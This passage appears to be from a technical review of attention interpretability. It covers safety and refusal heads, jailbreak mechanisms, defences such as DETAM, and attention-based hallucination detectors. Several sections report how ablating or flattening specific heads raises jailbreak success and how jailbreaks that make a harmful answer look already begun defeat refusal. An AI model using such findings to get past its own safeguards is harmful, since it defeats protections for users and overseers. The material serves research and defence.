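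Dangal and Shakya also report the effects in the table in percentage points without defining what they measure. Their only formula for "degradation" describes how attention declines with distance, not the quality of predictions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a general increase in attention to function words to help. It doesn't rule out an effect from changing a few selected heads, since a uniform change could help in some heads and do harm in others.

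A further experiment tested whether models with a steeper decline in attention are worse at finding facts. Each prompt contained four sentences about people with made-up names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. With 200 trials at each distance, OPT succeeded 84% of the time at a distance of 80 tokens and the smaller Llama 58.5%. Llama's attention declines more steeply than OPT's, so its lower score is what the attention curves predict, though Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what the curves predict.

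The trend within each model is better evidence for their view. OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though its average attention fell over that range. But the facts were also further apart in the longer prompts, which may have made them easier to keep separate.

### When the most-attended part has little effect

Three studies from 2026 compared how much attention something received with how much it affected the output. All three found mismatches, but they measured quite different things.

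*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) describes a transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, as rank 0 or rank 1. Rank 0 curves have finitely many solutions in fractions, and rank 1 curves have infinitely many. The model has two layers and about 500,000 parameters. It receives 128 numbers computed from a curve, one per position, and predicts the curve's rank with about 99% accuracy.

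Konda used activation patching on 200 pairs of curves, replacing the internal vector at one position of a rank-1 curve with the vector from a rank-0 curve. Patching position 31 had the largest effect, moving the output 3.4% of the way to the result for the rank-0 curve. Yet the attention head Konda used for comparison gave position 31 less than 1% of its attention and gave the most, 10.1%, to position 11, where patching moved the output by less than 1%.

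The attention weights still reflected the broad pattern. Numbers at prime positions determine the rest, and in 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to others. Seven of the ten most influential positions were also prime. The mismatch was in which prime positions mattered most, but Konda compared the patching effects with the weights of only one of the four first-layer heads, so another head may have attended more to position 31. Position 31 may also have had a long value vector, in which case a value-aware measure might have ranked it correctly. The study is a clear example of how a heat map can mislead about details, but a result from such a small model working on number sequences is little evidence of how often this happens in language models.

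*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studies weights assigned to layers instead of tokens. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream at full strength. In the design Javadov tested, the model instead learns softmax weights for combining its initial token vectors with the outputs of earlier groups of layers, called blocks. These routing weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, and are as easy to record.

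The test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 200 artificial prompts that list pairs such as names and colours and then ask for one of them. Javadov removed one source at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. The table compares each source's average weight with the effect of removing it, measured as the fall in the correct answer's log probability.

| Source | Weight, input to attention | Cost of removal | Weight, input to feed-forward | Cost of removal |
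| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The weights were roughly right for the input to attention, where the two sources with the largest weights also mattered most. They were badly misleading for the input to the feed-forward networks, where the initial token vectors had less than half the weight of the current block, but removing them hurt performance five times as much.

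Averaging over layers may account for some of this. Nearly all the damage from removing the initial token vectors came from the first third of the layers, where the model has only two to four sources to combine. The weight on the initial token vectors in those layers may be well above the overall average of 0.228. Javadov also averaged the weights only at the last token and only for prompts that the model answered correctly, about half of the 200, but measured the damage on all of them. The results therefore show that an average weight can hide an influential source, not that the weight in each layer would have been just as misleading.

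As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model, trained without routing weights, into the new design and set those weights by a fixed formula. The formula gave the current block an average weight of 0.84 regardless of the prompt. A plot of these weights would suggest a strong preference for recent information, even though the model had learned no such preference.

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured ordinary attention and compared it with behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, 50 tasks with a command-line tool that always failed. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, they inserted a message that either gave technical information or offered support, telling the model that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop. They wrote each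 kind in an impersonal and a first-person style, and made a fifth message by scrambling the words of the supportive first-person one. The attention figures come from the 36 tasks in which they could record all five messages.

| Message | Length in words | Share of attention | Tasks abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
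| Supportive, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Supportive, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Supportive, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention and had no measurable effect on behaviour. The model averaged 33.3 attempts per task with it and 33.2 with no message. The intelligible version received less attention but reduced the average to 26.7 and made the model give up far more often.

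Santana and Vico say attention followed how surprising the words were. Their data support this only for the two 36-word messages, which contain the same words in a different order. Among the four intelligible messages, attention also rises steadily with length, so the longer ones may have drawn more attention only because they had more tokens.

This study is hard to generalise from for other reasons too. Only 8 of the model's 32 layers use the kind of attention that produces ordinary weights, and the figures are averages over the heads in the last of those 8. If a few heads responded strongly to the supportive message, the average might barely show it. The study also covers one specific behaviour, giving up on a broken tool, in one fairly small model.

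Even so, the study is a good counterexample to the idea that the text that gets the most attention must be controlling the model's behaviour. It does not show that attention was irrelevant to the message that worked. A scrambled message gives the model little to act on however much attention it gets, but the intelligible one might not have worked if the model had been unable to attend to it. Testing this would require changing only the attention that the intelligible message receives.

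## Causal tests of the heads behind refusal

Researchers who study refusal often intervene directly on attention heads, usually one at a time. They use four methods that measure different things, so a head can look essential under one and minor under another.

### Four tests on one refusal

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) use pairs of prompts that differ by one word. "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" normally leads to a refusal, but the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb" gets an answer.

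Suppose a small chat model refuses when its refusal score is positive. The score is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. An early head, the detector, attends from the last token to "bomb" and adds a signal to the residual stream. The signal's strength is 1.5 on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one. Each unit of signal raises the refusal score by 3, with 1 coming directly and 2 through a later refusal head. Other components supply the rest of the score.

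Ablation sets the detector's output to zero on the harmful prompt. This removes 1.5 units of signal, so the score falls by 4.5, to −0.5, and the model answers. The test shows whether the model's refusal of this prompt depends on this head's output.

Activation patching replaces the detector's output with its output on the harmless prompt, and the later layers compute as usual. The signal drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the score from 4 to 1, so the model still refuses. This shows that 3 of the 6 points of difference between the two prompts pass through the head. Ablation had a larger effect because it also removed the 0.5 units that the head adds on both prompts, which are unrelated to the word "bomb".

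Path patching restricts the replacement to one route, so the refusal head receives the detector's output from the harmless run while everything else receives the original output. The score falls only to 2, which means that two thirds of the detector's effect travels through the refusal head.

Attention knockout prevents one token from drawing on another. The researcher sets the relevant score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight zero and increases the others. Suppose the detector gives 0.5 of its attention to "bomb", 0.1 to other words and 0.4 to a sink, which supply 1.3, 0.2 and 0 units of signal respectively. Blocking "bomb" doubles the remaining weights, so the other words supply 0.4 units and the refusal score becomes 0.7. This tests whether the head needs to move information directly from the blocked token to the last one.

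| Test on the harmful prompt | Detector's signal | Refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.5 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Activation patching | 0.5 | 1 |
| Path patching | 0.5 for the refusal head, 1.5 elsewhere | 2 |
| Attention knockout | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Of the four methods, only knockout changes the head's attention weights without changing its value vectors, so it comes closest to testing a heat map. A researcher can also block the last token's attention to "bomb" in every head at once, but information about the bomb may still reach the last token through the words in between, which can attend to "bomb" themselves.

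### Does refusal depend on a few heads?

Zhou and colleagues looked for safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and in Vicuna-7b, a chat model built on the same base model. They disabled each head in two ways. The first, which is close to ordinary ablation, shrank the head's value vectors almost to zero. The second made the head's attention uniform, so that each token gave equal weight to itself and every earlier token. Like knockout, the second method changes the attention weights and keeps the value vectors.

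Researchers scored each attention head by how much disabling it shifted the model's next-word probabilities on a harmful request. Because a shift doesn't always make the model more likely to comply, they also generated answers and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Making attention uniform in the highest-scoring head raised this rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2, averaged over three sets of requests, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna. They chose the head separately for each request, so these figures don't measure the effect of disabling any one head across all requests.

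A second version of the score selects heads for a whole dataset by how much disabling them changes the model's internal vectors for harmful requests as a group. The table shows how much attack success against Llama-2 rose, in percentage points, on two sets of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench.

| Heads chosen for | Change to the heads | One head | Three heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
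| The whole dataset | Uniform attention | 63 and 58 | 72 and 68 |
| The whole dataset | Output near zero | 1 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| Each request | Uniform attention | 66 and 62 | 33 and 39 |
| Each request | Output near zero | 7 and 3 | 32 and 41 |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few fixed heads produce refusal. If the model needed those heads' output, removing it should have had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety heads extract crucial information from the prompt, and that uniform attention prevents this. They suggest that shrinking the heads' output has little effect because the model has redundant parameters, so some safety heads may look unimportant in this test.

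Another possible explanation is that uniform attention disrupts later layers in a way that suppressing the head's output would not. A head with uniform attention still adds a full-strength vector, but that vector now blends information from the whole prompt. If so, the experiment would show that corrupting a head can break refusal, but not that refusal normally depends on it. The two ablations also had little overlap between their top ten heads, so applying both to the same heads would be a better comparison.

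Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention parameters of Llama-2-7b-chat with those of its base model, which had not had safety training, and left the other parameters unchanged. The combined model was nearly as safe as the chat model, so safety training cannot have stored refusal only in the attention heads. The heads may supply information about the request that other parts of the model learned to use.

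### Safety heads and continuation heads

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) study jailbreaks that make a harmful answer look as if it has already begun. They propose that these prompts set the model's tendency to continue text, learned in pre-training, against its tendency to decline, learned in safety training.

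The experiment compared ordinary prompts, which Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually refused, with jailbreak versions of the same requests. It used path patching on 100 samples, replacing one head's output at a time and keeping the other components fixed. A small number of heads in the middle and late layers stood out. The paper describes patching outputs from the jailbreak run into the ordinary run, but its formula makes sense only for patches in the other direction. With the patching as described, heads with no effect would get the highest scores.

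In the next test, which does not depend on that formula, Deng and colleagues set the top ten heads to zero, one at a time, on the jailbreak prompts. They called a head a safety head if attack success rose without it and a continuation head if attack success fell. They then zeroed several heads together and compared the results with the average for three groups of random heads. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2, in percent.

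| Heads set to zero | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Three safety heads | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Three continuation heads | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Three random heads | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

Removing random heads had little effect, so general damage does not explain the other results. But about two thirds of the attacks on AdvBench still failed without the three safety heads, so other parts of the model also help it resist this jailbreak.

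Deng and colleagues also tested whether safety heads recognise harm or carry out the refusal. They asked each model whether a request was harmful and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Llama-2 recognised 89.0% of harmful requests normally and 51.5% with its safety heads set to zero, which suggests that these heads help it recognise harm. Qwen2.5 recognised 97.1% either way, but only 44.6% when its safety heads were made five times as strong. The researchers concluded that the heads in Qwen2.5 mainly produce refusals, which overrode the correct "yes".

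The evidence for Llama-2 is better. Multiplying a head's output by five can disrupt a model in many ways, so a wrong answer then may not show what the head normally does. The comparison does show that "safety head" describes an effect on behaviour, and that heads with this label can have different functions.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports attention heads whose normal output makes refusal less likely in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Weakening a small share of these heads brought the probability of harmful outputs below 10%.

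### From detection to refusal

Chu and colleagues traced a route like the one in the toy example. They selected "harmful detection heads" by attention alone, using 51 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A head scored highly if its attention from the last token to the word that differed between the prompts was greater on the harmful one. They selected refusal heads by output, choosing those that add vectors along a refusal direction. This direction is the average difference between the model's internal vectors during responses to harmful and harmless prompts.

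In six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, zeroing the detection heads reduced the refusal heads' contribution along this direction. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. Chu and colleagues then swapped the detection heads' outputs between the paired prompts. The table shows what share of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution each swap accounted for.

| Model | Harmless output into harmful run | Harmful output into harmless run |
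| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In five of the models, attention weights did lead researchers to heads that causally influenced the refusal heads. But the patches replaced whole outputs, so they do not show that the change in attention produced the effect. The researchers also measured the refusal heads' contribution, not whether the model refused.

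Swaps into the harmful run were always less effective than swaps into the harmless run. Redundancy would explain this, because the harmful run still has other sources of the signal when a swap removes one, while the harmless run has none until a swap adds one.

In Llama-3, removing the harmful signal from the detection heads had almost no effect on the refusal heads, yet doubling the strength of the detection heads raised the rate of safe responses to one automated attack from 72% to 97%. The detection heads may influence responses without going through the refusal heads. Or doubling their strength may create an effect they don't normally have, so a successful defence doesn't prove that the model normally uses the proposed mechanism.

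Some studies find no important single heads. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusal rate unchanged. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced head outputs at the last token with outputs from prompts the model had answered. No head reversed more than 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones.

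These results may reflect real differences between models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds refusal concentrated in a small group of heads and proposes a training method that spreads it across more heads. If training can change the concentration, no single number of safety heads will be right for language models in general. The evidence supports the claim that particular heads influence refusal in particular models, but not the broader claim that a few heads contain refusal.

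### Averaged maps of jailbreak prompts

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) average the attention weights in each layer of three chat models over all heads and all benign prompts, do the same for jailbreak prompts, and subtract one map from the other. The differences are consistent and confined to certain areas. From this they conclude that jailbreaks work through "targeted changes in information flow rather than global attention disruption".

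Comparing attention maps for jailbreak and benign prompts cannot establish that attention contributes to the model's compliance. Jailbreak prompts are worded differently and often involve role-play or long lists of rules, so their attention would differ even if it played no part in compliance. Using two prompts that differ by only one word, such as "bomb" and "model", avoids most of this problem. Averaging over prompts also combines the weights on different words that share a position, and averaging over heads can cancel opposite changes in a safety head and a continuation head.

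Kadali and Papalexakis ran an intervention, but it did not test the maps. They trained classifiers on the outputs of attention blocks and whole layers, then skipped the components whose outputs looked most like those from jailbreaks. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. Skipping attention blocks stopped 61 of 100 jailbreaks, and skipping layer outputs stopped 78. They counted broken or incoherent text as a success, so the figures combine safer behaviour with loss of function. However, benign prompts still got normal answers in 92 and 94 cases out of 100, so the intervention did not break the model on every input.

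*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared attention in runs where models complied with jailbreaks and runs where they refused. Overall attention magnitudes were nearly identical in every layer, and the paper concludes that coarse attention statistics do not explain compliance. However, removing carefully selected heads reduced compliance. Some heads can therefore affect compliance even when average attention barely differs between the two kinds of runs.

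### DETAM and the random-head control

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, also start from attention weights but then change them. DETAM is a defence against jailbreaks that tries to strengthen a model's attention to what the user is really asking for. For each head, the researchers compute the average attention to the words of the underlying request, A(P), and to the words that the attacker added, A(T). They combine these into one score:

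S = (A(P) − A(T)) / A(P)

If a head gives each request word 0.02 of its attention and each added word 0.03, its score is −0.5. Li and colleagues average each head's scores separately over attacks the model resisted and attacks that succeeded, then select heads whose two averages differ by more than a threshold. In the method section, they select heads with a strongly negative difference, but in the later analysis they select heads with a strongly positive one, which fits their stated aim better.

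For each new prompt, DETAM uses a language model to identify the underlying request. It then raises the selected heads' attention to the words of that request while the model generates its first five tokens. The formula for this step also looks wrong. It multiplies entries of the attention mask by 5, but in a standard mask the entry for every visible token is zero, so the multiplication would change nothing. The actual code presumably does something else.

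Across five attacks, each tested on 100 harmful requests, DETAM reduced the average attack success rate from 46.0% to 1.2% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna-13b. These figures come from searching the answers for refusal phrases. When an AI judge scored the answers instead, the rate fell from 31.8% to 0.8% in Llama and from 61.6% to 2.2% in Vicuna.

A random-head control shows how much the choice of heads matters. Li and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3-8B, using the heads selected in Llama-2 by their attention shift. One attack normally succeeded 96% of the time. The defence lowered this to 4% with the selected heads and to 22% with the same number of random heads. Random heads therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement. The experiment is decent evidence that more attention to the request can restore refusal, but much weaker evidence that the selected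 heads are where the jailbreak took effect.

Deng and colleagues also used random heads as a control, but got a very different result. Their defence, which strengthens safety heads and counteracts continuation heads, reduced attack success in Llama-2 from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench, but only to 24% with random heads. Selecting heads by ablation mattered much more in that study than selecting them by attention did in DETAM, although the attacks and interventions also differed.

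DETAM makes models refuse more in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it raised Llama-2's rate of mistaken refusals from 32.0% to 66.4%. Some of the protection may therefore come from this general increase in refusals rather than from better recognition of the user's intent. Changing attention may also not work reliably elsewhere. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, adding a bias to attention scores had weak and inconsistent effects, even in heads that ablation had identified as important.

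### How causal tests go wrong

When a researcher disables one head, later heads may compensate, so the model behaves normally and the head looks unimportant. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports what seems to be this effect in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating a name from earlier in the text, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough.

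Two remedies are to hold the other heads fixed or to disable heads together. Joint tests quickly become impractical. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of n components requires 2ⁿ runs. Zhou and colleagues instead start with the most important head and repeatedly add the one that matters most once those already chosen are disabled. This shortcut can miss two heads that substitute for each other.

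Arora and colleagues instead train a ranking of all components. At each step they choose a random number k and mostly preserve the top k components, while moving the rest toward their values from a comparison prompt. They then adjust the ranking so the model keeps its original answer. The ranks therefore come from testing components in groups. The method scored 5.6 on a benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A single ranking still can't describe every interaction, because a head's importance may depend on which others are present.

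**Zeroing a head can put the model in an unfamiliar state.** Later layers may depend on a head's nearly constant output, as they do with sinks. Mean ablation reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average. In the toy example, the detector's average over the two prompts is 1.0, so mean ablation lowers the refusal score from 4 to 2.5, while zeroing lowers it to −0.5. For an inactive head whose output is always near zero, the two methods give almost the same result.

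Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, caution that an average can itself be abnormal for an unusual input. Disabling random heads as a control and reading the model's answers both help to detect general disruption. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, attack success fell when they disabled more than about three heads, partly because the model produced nonsense. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* describes the opposite error, in which a search for refusal phrases suggested that the model had stopped refusing when it had only begun to write gibberish.

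**Patching results depend on the comparison prompt.** Patching can detect only what differs between the two runs. If the harmless prompt were a question about the history of bomb disposal, a head that responds to the word "bomb" might have the same output on both prompts. Patching it would then change nothing, even if the head plays a part in refusal. Deng and colleagues compared two arrangements of the same harmful request, so their patches were unlikely to find heads that respond to its content the same way in both. Researchers can address this by using several kinds of comparison and patching in both directions.

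Researchers often estimate patching effects with gradients, which cover every component in one backward pass instead of requiring a separate run for each. The estimate is poor and can miss large effects when the softmax is saturated, meaning one token already has nearly all the attention.

Suppose "bomb" has an attention weight α of 0.999. The gradient of this weight with respect to the token's score is α(1 − α), or about 0.001. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the gradient-based estimate of the drop in weight is 0.01, but the weight actually drops by 0.956, to 0.043. The estimate is too small by a factor of almost 100 because the softmax is nearly flat at the original score and much steeper at lower scores.

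Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. Another precaution is to actually patch the highest-ranked heads, along with a random sample of low-ranked ones, which can reveal important heads that the shortcut missed.

Kadem and Zheng note that ablation mostly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Patching the harmful signal into a harmless run comes closer to testing sufficiency. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, that patch never accounted for more than 71% of the refusal heads' response, so the detection heads did not fully explain the response in any of the six models.

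### Tracing why a head attends where it does

None of the four methods explains why the detector attends to "bomb" in the first place. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic address this by breaking the attention score into parts. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions called features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Once the vectors at both tokens are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

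s = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢᵀ W kⱼ

Here qᵢ is a feature at the current token, kⱼ is a feature at the other token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose the last token in the bomb example has features for "request for instructions" and "end of question", and "bomb" has features for "weapon" and "noun". If the four pairs contribute 3.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 4.0, and three quarters of it comes from the match between "request for instructions" and "weapon".

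The method also calculates how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another. This value-aware measure accounts for both the attention weight and what the head's value and output matrices do to the feature. It helps identify which attention patterns are worth explaining.

Kamath and colleagues tested such an explanation by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in those heads' queries only. Attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger evidence than a heat map or a head ablation alone, because it traces the effect of specific features through the attention pattern to the answer.

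The published examples concern names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and simple facts, not refusal. The method also explains attention scores more directly than it explains attention weights. A head may attend to "bomb" because every other token has a low score, and finding the features that lowered those scores still requires manual inspection. The autoencoder sometimes misses part of a vector, which leaves a gap in the explanation. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) pursue the same goal by looking for the low-dimensional signals that earlier components write into tokens and that cause later heads to attend to those tokens.

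## Hallucination detectors built on attention

Several hallucination detectors built on attention separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance, but it's much less clear that they work for the reason proposed. The argument is that if a model attends less to the article it is summarising, it must be relying more on its training and on the words it has just written, so it is more likely to invent something.

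### Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues turned the argument into a measurement in 2024. At each generated token, they compute a lookback ratio for every head:

ratio = C / (C + G)

C is the average attention weight per prompt token, and G is the average weight per token of the answer so far. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the 1,024 results to a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the text is supported.

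The detector's training data came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its judgments matched human ones in 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. On marked passages from the same task it was trained on, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 for questions and 0.89 for summaries.

Many useful heads have a higher ratio on invented text than on supported text, so neglect of the source can't be the whole explanation. Chuang and colleagues trained one detector on the 100 heads whose high ratios pointed most strongly to supported text, and another on the 100 that pointed most strongly to invented text. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, these detectors had AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.744, compared with 0.853 for a detector that used all heads. Chuang and colleagues conjecture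 that heads of the second kind keep the answer consistent with itself, but they did not test this.

The ratio also mixes attention to the document with attention to sinks and the length of the answer. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 10 so far. A head gives 0.70 of its attention to a sink at the start of the prompt, 0.20 to the rest of the prompt and 0.10 to the answer. C is 0.009 and G is 0.01, so the ratio is 0.47. If the sink's share falls to 0.50 and the rest of the prompt gets 0.40, the head gives the rest of the prompt twice as much attention, but the ratio is still 0.47. If the three shares instead stay the same while the answer grows to 50 tokens, G falls to 0.002 and the ratio rises to 0.82.

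Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve summaries. The model drafted eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector picked the one it scored highest. On a new set of articles, the share of accurate summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method chooses between continuations without changing the attention weights, so the result doesn't show that more attention to the article would have made any of them more accurate.

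### LLM-Check and self-attention

In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) wanted a detector that needs no labelled examples. Their attention score is the average logarithm of the weight each token gives to itself, taken over all tokens and heads. The score comes from the determinant of the attention map. Because the causal mask sets every weight above the diagonal to zero, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' weights on themselves.

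Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this score on Llama-3.1-8B with template answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, changing one property of the answers at a time. The AUROC for detecting large numerical errors was 0.86 in multiplication, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. When they pooled the three subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.60 because the score's typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

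Other changes to the answers had much larger effects. The pooled AUROC was 0.83 for answers cut off early, but 0.08 for answers that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Length may explain both results. If every token spread its attention evenly, the score would be −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −2.12 for one of 20, because the share a token gives itself shrinks as the text before it grows. The detector would then rate shortened answers as more likely to be hallucinated and repeated answers as less likely.

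Yeats and colleagues improved the score by comparing each answer with copies that had the number slightly altered, which keeps the length and subject nearly constant. For the smallest errors, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.89, but the method requires someone to locate the number to check.

Researchers disagree on the direction of the effect. Yeats and colleagues report that hallucinations are associated with higher attention scores. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the SinkProbe detector, says that the LLM-Check researchers observed lower ones. Anyone using the score on a new task would need labelled examples to find out which direction holds there, which removes much of the benefit of a training-free method.

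### Laplacian eigenvalues and sink scores

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, began with a different idea. They treated the attention map as a network of tokens and suspected that hallucinations go with bottlenecks in the flow of information. Graph theory studies bottlenecks with a matrix called the Laplacian, here defined as

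L = D − A

where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry of D is the average weight that a token receives from itself and all later tokens. The detector takes the largest eigenvalues of L from every head and feeds them to a logistic regression.

A matrix's eigenvalues usually depend on all its entries together, which is why they can reveal a bottleneck. But the causal mask makes L triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are just its diagonal entries. For token i, this gives

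λᵢ = sᵢ − αᵢᵢ

where αᵢᵢ is the token's weight on itself. The other term, sᵢ, is the average weight the token receives, which researchers call its sink score because they use it to find attention sinks. The two groups of researchers overlap, and the SinkProbe paper describes this result as surprising. The features say how much attention each token gets, with its self-attention subtracted, and nothing more about the shape of the network. The detector worked, but not by finding bottlenecks in the sense that had motivated it.

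In a four-token text, for example, the second token's attention weights might be 0.8 and 0.2, the third's 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the fourth's 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Token | Sink score | Weight on itself | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first token has the highest sink score and the lowest eigenvalue. It can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue can't be above zero. A detector that keeps only the few largest eigenvalues will usually leave out the strongest sink and rely on later ones. The two sets of features are therefore less alike than the formula suggests.

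The attention score from LLM-Check is also connected to sinks, but more loosely. In the example, the score is −1.38. It would fall to −1.55 if 0.05 of the fourth token's attention shifted from itself to the first token. If that 0.05 came from the third token instead, the sink would grow by the same amount but the score would not change.

The SinkProbe paper acknowledges that no exact formula links Lookback Lens to sinks. The two are connected because a head's attention weights sum to 1. A sink in the answer therefore lowers the lookback ratio, while a sink in the prompt raises it whether or not the head draws on the document.

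### SinkProbe

For each head, SinkProbe sorts the sink scores of all tokens in the prompt and answer and keeps the k highest, without recording which tokens they belong to. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so with k = 10 each answer yields 6,720 numbers. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong.

The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, SQuADv2 includes reading comprehension questions, HaluEvalQA is a hallucination benchmark, and GSM8K and UMWP contain math problems. A program checked the GSM8K answers, and GPT-4.1 compared the answers for the other datasets with reference answers. The researchers trained on four fifths of each dataset's answers, tested on the rest, and repeated this five times.

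The comparison covers SinkProbe and six other detectors that use only attention maps. One uses the LLM-Check score directly, and another feeds each head's value of that score to a trained classifier. A third uses the eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which are the largest self-attention weights. The others are the Laplacian detector, Lookback Lens and MTopDiv, which measures how closely attention ties the answer to the prompt. The table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over the four models.

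| Dataset | LLM-Check | LLM-Check, trained | Self-attention | Laplacian | Lookback Lens | MTopDiv | SinkProbe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
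| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| UMWP | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was usually about 0.01 or less, while the standard deviation across the five repetitions ranged from 0.004 to 0.06. The comparison also slightly favored SinkProbe over Lookback Lens, because the researchers reported SinkProbe's best result from nine values of k, and Lookback Lens has no such setting. SinkProbe trailed by the most on UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, where it reached 0.757 and the trained version of LLM-Check reached 0.809.

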